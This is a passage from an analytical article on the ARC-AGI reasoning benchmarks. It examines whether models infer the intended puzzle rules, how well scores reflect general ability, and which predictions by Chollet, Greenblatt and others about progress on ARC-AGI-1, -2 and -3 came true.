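The researchers tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving them the puzzles first as text and then as images. Each model had one attempt per grid. The researchers then judged every rule by hand as intended, unintended (it fits the demonstrations but misses the concept) or wrong. For comparison, they used answers from people who saw the puzzles as images in the 2023 study.

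In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead looked for the rarest numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

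For these results, the models used medium reasoning effort and could run Python. The last-column figures for text and for people are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Solver | Format | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Intended rule, among all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46% |
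| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 24% |
| People | Images | 73.0% | 91.1% of classifiable rules | At least 54% |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but for 27% of its correct grids, the rule it gave was wrong or not the intended one. The paper puts the share for people at about 7%. It gets that figure by counting the 19% of human rules that were missing or too vague to judge as if they were the intended ones. Excluding them raises the figure to 9%, which is still far below o3's.

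Ranking the models by accuracy was also misleading. When the puzzles were presented as text, o3's score for correct grids was 20 points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Much of o3's lead came from using unintended rules that happened to work and from applying its rules more accurately.

When the puzzles were shown as images, the scores instead understated how well the models understood them. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid, about four times as often for Gemini. They often drew the wrong grid even when they understood the puzzle, partly because they misjudged the grid's size.

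A stated rule may not be how a model solved the puzzle, though Beger and colleagues found that the rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked. The comparison with people is less secure, because the models saw numbers, which have a natural order, while people saw colours, which don't. Some people might also have sorted by number if given digits. The study covers only models from 2025, and ConceptARC is easier than the tests on which later models score close to the maximum.

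### One test input is not much evidence

Most ARC tasks have a single test input, so a rule that works only some of the time can still earn full credit. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their new puzzles ten test inputs. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the inputs correctly, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

More than 60% of Qwen's correct answers must therefore have come from puzzles where it got at least one other input wrong. Some of those errors were probably mistakes in drawing the grid. But if its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all ten inputs right on only about 1% of the puzzles, so it must have inferred some rules fully and others only partly.

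Gemini and Claude scored 87% and 77% on counting when they read the old ConceptARC puzzles as text, which made it their best or second-best concept. On the new puzzles, counting was the worst concept for the two strongest models, which scored 33% and 28% on it. The models are different, and the new counting puzzles may be harder. But the old puzzles have been public since 2023, so earlier exposure may also have raised the scores on them.

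Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar activity even when their rules differed a lot. Puzzles about the same concept, such as inside and outside, grouped together much less clearly. The models had learned something more general than individual puzzles, but it wasn't organised around the concepts the designers had in mind.

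### Is AI reasoning limited by knowledge?

Chollet and colleagues offer a broader explanation for high scores. They argue that reasoning models do well in a field only if their training covered enough of its knowledge and the field has a reliable way to check answers. Maths, programming and the grid puzzles meet both conditions. People, they argue, can reason well even about things they know little about.

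OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on simple puzzle games even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Its score on the public games nearly tripled with better memory settings, so part of what looked like a limit on its reasoning came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

Later results are harder to reconcile with the claim. By November 2026, about eight months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on its hidden environments using its maker's memory features, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% without such help. The designers had deliberately avoided making the environments resemble existing games. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said at launch that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress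 towards AGI.

The Foundation could answer that these games still meet both conditions. Finishing a level signals success, and companies could have generated practice games modelled on the 25 public ones. It isn't publicly known whether they did, but if so, the hidden games were more familiar to the models than they seemed.

Mathematics is a stronger test of the claim, because nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. Faisal reports that the Foundation highlighted two proofs from 2026. One was OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force. The other was a proof by Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had written that machines capable of efficiently producing "paradigm-shifting innovation remain firmly within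 the realm of science fiction".

The proofs don't refute the claim as Chollet and colleagues stated it, because mathematics has an enormous literature and a computer can check a formal proof. But "enough knowledge" now has to mean knowledge of a problem's background, not of its answer. Human mathematicians need years of background too, so the contrast between AI and people looks much weaker than Chollet and colleagues suggest.

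The claim could also become impossible to disprove, because the Foundation can explain any failure by saying that the model's training didn't cover the field, and any success by saying that it did. To prevent this, researchers would need to measure coverage before testing the model. The condition about checkable answers is easier to test. None of these successes counts against it, because games and proofs both have clear standards of success. Researchers looking for exceptions would do better to test models in fields where experts disagree about what makes a good answer.

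### Is it only a skill at puzzles?

Other critics think a high score would mean little even if nobody had practised. The Decoder argued in late 2025 that the industry had produced "specialized reasoning machines" that could meet almost any target given enough computing power and artificial data. When someone objected that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC, the company agreed but said the system behind it was meant for general use.

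Critics have good examples of systems whose ARC-AGI scores don't match their general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, though it can't hold a conversation or write code. GPT-5.6 Sol could prove a famous conjecture but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

In 2019, Chollet called his hopes for the test highly speculative. His main supporting evidence was that similar puzzles in IQ tests predict how well people do on other mental tasks. But he also argued that a machine can acquire skill at chess in a different way from a person, and the same may be true of ARC's coloured-grid puzzles.

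He predicted that a solver with human-level scores could learn a wide range of other tasks from a handful of demonstrations. Faisal reports that the winning programs of 2026 are open source and run offline, so anyone could test this prediction by trying Chen's system on tasks other than ARC puzzles. If it failed badly, that would be strong evidence for the critics.

The definition of intelligence behind the test is also disputed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence consists of learning new skills efficiently, but accepts that such learning is one sign of it. Chollet never claimed that his definition was the only valid one. According to The Decoder, he has also said that solving ARC is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. This position is sensible, but it makes a high score less informative than a low one was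 supposed to be.

### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

If the tasks work as intended, practising on generated puzzles should help much less, because a model would have to come up with something its practice didn't contain. But scoring may be difficult, because a model could produce an idea the judges didn't foresee, whereas a grid puzzle has one right answer and a game has a clear win. Every earlier version also used tasks that ordinary people could solve, and it isn't obvious what kinds of things most people could invent in a 90-minute session.

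## Which predictions about the stall came true?

Most of the public predictions about the stall can now be checked. Chollet was right that larger base models wouldn't solve ARC-AGI-1 by themselves. But in June 2024 he doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and OpenAI's o3 preview did so in about six months. Several other predictions are hard to score because people meant different things by "language model" and "new ideas".

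### The debate at the launch

The founders launched ARC Prize with the claim that progress towards AGI had stalled. Its home page still carried the slogan "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." on or after 19 September 2024, the month in which OpenAI released o1-preview. The claim was a fair description of base models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 but a poor guide to what came next. Greenblatt disagreed that progress had stalled, as did the host of Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, a podcast interview with Knoop.

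On launch day, in the interview *Francois Chollet*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why the following year's biggest language model wouldn't simply solve the puzzles. Chollet replied that such models mostly retrieve stored solutions. He gave the example of the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter by the same number of places. He said models could handle shifts of three or five because those are common online, but failed at nine, even though the method is the same.

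Patel countered that models could learn from a prompt. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model could then translate into it. Chollet assumed that the model was reusing templates from its training data. He said that if Patel were right, language models would already do well on ARC.

Patel, partly playing devil's advocate, also gave several reasons to expect higher scores soon. The best came from friends who were optimistic about language models. They expected developers to use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to correct answers, and thought this would be fairly straightforward to add within a couple of years. Chollet called that part "very hard and unobvious". Three months later, OpenAI released o1-preview and outlined a training method that closely matches the one Patel's friends described. They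 were right about the method and, if anything, too cautious about the timing. Chollet may still have been right about the difficulty, since OpenAI must have started work well before the interview.

Patel also pointed out that scores on other tests had risen slowly and then quickly approached 100%. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 later followed the same pattern. His other two reasons held up less well. He suggested that models trained on images from the start would find the puzzles much easier, but adding images raised GPT-4o's score only modestly. He also argued that language models were at least ten times smaller than the brain, counting each connection between brain cells as a parameter. The Tiny Recursive Model's later success shows that size can't have been the main obstacle on ARC-AGI-1.

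Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. He said a high score would mean little if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles. The o3 preview scored 87.5% in December 2024, and OpenAI disclosed training on only 300 of the public tasks. Chollet was therefore wrong, unless o3 doesn't count as a language model.

Knoop didn't expect anyone to win the Grand Prize in 2024, and nobody did. He also thought that ARC was "going to take years to solve", which is too vague to score. OpenAI passed 85% within months at thousands of dollars per task, but no contest entry passed 85% on either set of grid puzzles until 2026. (Knoop promised in the interview to raise the $500,000 Grand Prize if ARC survived three months. That probably explains why Mitchell's essay gives $500,000 and ARC Prize later listed $600,000.)

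One of Chollet's predictions isn't due until 2029. He told Patel that there would be more software engineers in five years' time, not fewer.

### Greenblatt's five probabilities

Greenblatt replied to the founders later in June. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* is unusual in this debate because it gives numbers:

| Probability | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and the ability to train GPT-4o could beat typical online workers for under $100 per task | Untested |
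| 35% | The same team could reach 85% | Untested |
| 60% | Greenblatt's method, used with a next-generation model that had much better vision, would beat typical online workers | Untested |
| 30% | That combination would reach 85% | Untested |
| 80% | Next-generation models such as GPT-5 would be able to raise scores substantially | Right |

The last one was an easy win, since GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

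Nobody seems to have run the experiments that the other four predictions describe. The o3 preview comes closest to the first two. With six attempts per puzzle, it scored 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks, far above the average online worker and just short of 85%. This cost about $22 per task at the price ARC Prize now uses. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 91.5%, but at $1,900 per task, well over Greenblatt's limit. However, OpenAI probably spent much more than $10 million and three people's time on o3, and may not have started from GPT-4o.

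The 70% prediction also looks reasonable in hindsight because the human score was lower than Greenblatt expected. He guessed that typical online workers would score about 70% on these tasks, but LeGris and colleagues later measured 64.2% with three attempts. By his own estimate, his method would have needed about 2 million programs per task to reach 70%, so his prediction relied mostly on what the team could achieve by training the model.

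He made two less formal predictions that also came true. He expected the leading language models to raise the record score, although the contest excluded them. He also argued that a method costing ten times as much as human labour would probably become far cheaper within a few years. By July 2026, the cost of a high score had fallen to cents per task.

### When both sides could claim the same result

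Greenblatt thought his 50% score on public tasks counted against Chollet, but Chollet claimed it as a success for program synthesis. Chollet has a good case, because he had told Patel in an interview before Greenblatt published that adding a code interpreter to a language model would be legitimate, and that the winning approach would combine deep learning with program search.

In the comments under Greenblatt's post, one reader quoted Chollet as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with symbolic programs. Someone replied that if any use of Python qualifies, the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary means very little. Human software engineers also do much worse without a computer to run their code. Another reader then suggested that the claim would be false if someone got a high score by prompting a language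 model with the puzzles and having it return the answers.

That has since happened. ARC Prize's tests of commercial models don't allow code execution, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 under those rules. Its weights are public, so it's less likely that a hidden search program produced the score. Neurosymbolic methods therefore weren't necessary by the reader's test.

Chollet already counted o3's chains of reasoning as programs, and he had told Patel that test-time training was "effectively a form of program synthesis" too. His use of the term therefore covers all the main methods that raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. He was right that program synthesis would succeed, but with a definition this broad, it's hard to think of a successful method that would have proved him wrong.

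Greenblatt's terms were almost as broad. He defined language models as AI systems that rely heavily on pretraining (learning from a huge body of text and other data) and basically continue the existing approach. He also expected ARC-AGI to be a test that "just gets solved by scale", given suitable tools and prompting. He can count o3 as a success for scale, because OpenAI used more computing to train it. But the extra computing went into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which Chollet can count as new ideas.

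Chollet's use of "language model" also shifted. In June 2024 he called the system built by Jack Cole of MindsAI part of "a branch of LLM approaches", even though it trained on every puzzle before answering. By that standard o3 was certainly a language model. But in December he wrote that o3 had fixed the basic limitation of language models, which puts it in a different category. That month ARC Prize wrote that progress had stalled because every notable system was a language model "built exclusively on the deep learning paradigm". It gave o1 as an example of what had changed, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o1 is also a deep learning model, trained in a new way.

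People betting on the outcome ran into the same problem. The prediction market question *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?* led to an argument over Greenblatt's result. One trader thought he needed just one more percentage point, while another was confident that his approach couldn't count. A better question would have specified how many attempts the model could make, whether it could run code, and which set of tasks it had to solve.

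The two sides disagreed on some points that later results could settle. Chollet said that making base models larger wouldn't be enough, and GPT-4.5's score of 10.3% in March 2025 supports him. Greenblatt correctly predicted that systems built on language models would soon do far better.

### Predictions about ARC-AGI-2

In ARC Prize's announcement of the o3 results, Chollet predicted that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce the model's score to "under 30% even at high compute". He was right, but far too optimistic about o3. ARC Prize reported in April 2025 that the released version didn't exceed 3%. The released version was a different model from the preview, and ARC Prize ran it without the preview's 1,024 attempts. But on ARC-AGI-1, going from six attempts to 1,024 had added only 12 points, so the extra attempts probably wouldn't have closed the 27-point gap between 3% and 30%.

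Chollet also wrote that a smart person would score over 95% on the new test without any training. The published human results can't confirm this because they are averages and pooled scores, not the score of one smart person.

The same announcement predicted that o3's abilities would become competitive with human labour on cost "within a fairly short timeline". This came true for these puzzles about a year later, when GPT-5.1 nearly matched the performance of the cheaper o3 mode for much less than a person would cost.

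In June 2025 ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-2 "completely unsolved" and took the uniformly poor results as a sign that the leading reasoning models shared limitations. It didn't say what the limitations were or how long they would last, so the claim is too vague to score as a prediction. Newer reasoning models passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of the year.

A sceptic on an online forum wrote in 2025 that it wouldn't be surprising if the top score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The top score that day was about 54%, roughly seven puzzles short of 60%. The guess was right, but it was worded so cautiously that a higher score wouldn't really have proved it wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69% the following month.

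### Engineering or new ideas?

After the 2025 contest, ARC Prize judged that reaching the 85% target on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap still required "science and ideas". Chollet and colleagues repeated this judgment in January 2026.

The first half of the original statement has held up well. GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% in April 2026, less than five months after the statement was made. Engineering also clearly helped on the contest's hardware, where Nguyen and Trinh gained many points, mostly by managing a model's time better.

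The second half was probably wrong, if "efficiency" meant getting high scores with little computing time. In 2026 Chen's winning entry scored 91.25% with the same average computing time per puzzle as the contest had allowed the 2025 winner, which scored 24%. Faisal attributes this progress to methods that researchers were already using in 2025, but Chen may have found an important new way to combine them. The code is open, so other researchers could remove one part at a time to see which parts account for the score.

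### How long would ARC-AGI-3 last?

The Foundation doesn't seem to have predicted how long ARC-AGI-3 would stay hard for AI. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that the new format would "require new ideas". This is again too vague to score, because AI companies haven't explained how they improved. According to The Decoder, at the launch in March 2026 the creators treated scores below 1% as a measure of how far AI was from human adaptability. On 3 September, just over five months later, ARC Prize reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness.

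The Foundation expected move counts to keep separating people from machines. This proved wrong within six months, because Astra, using its maker's memory features, usually needed fewer moves than the median successful person.
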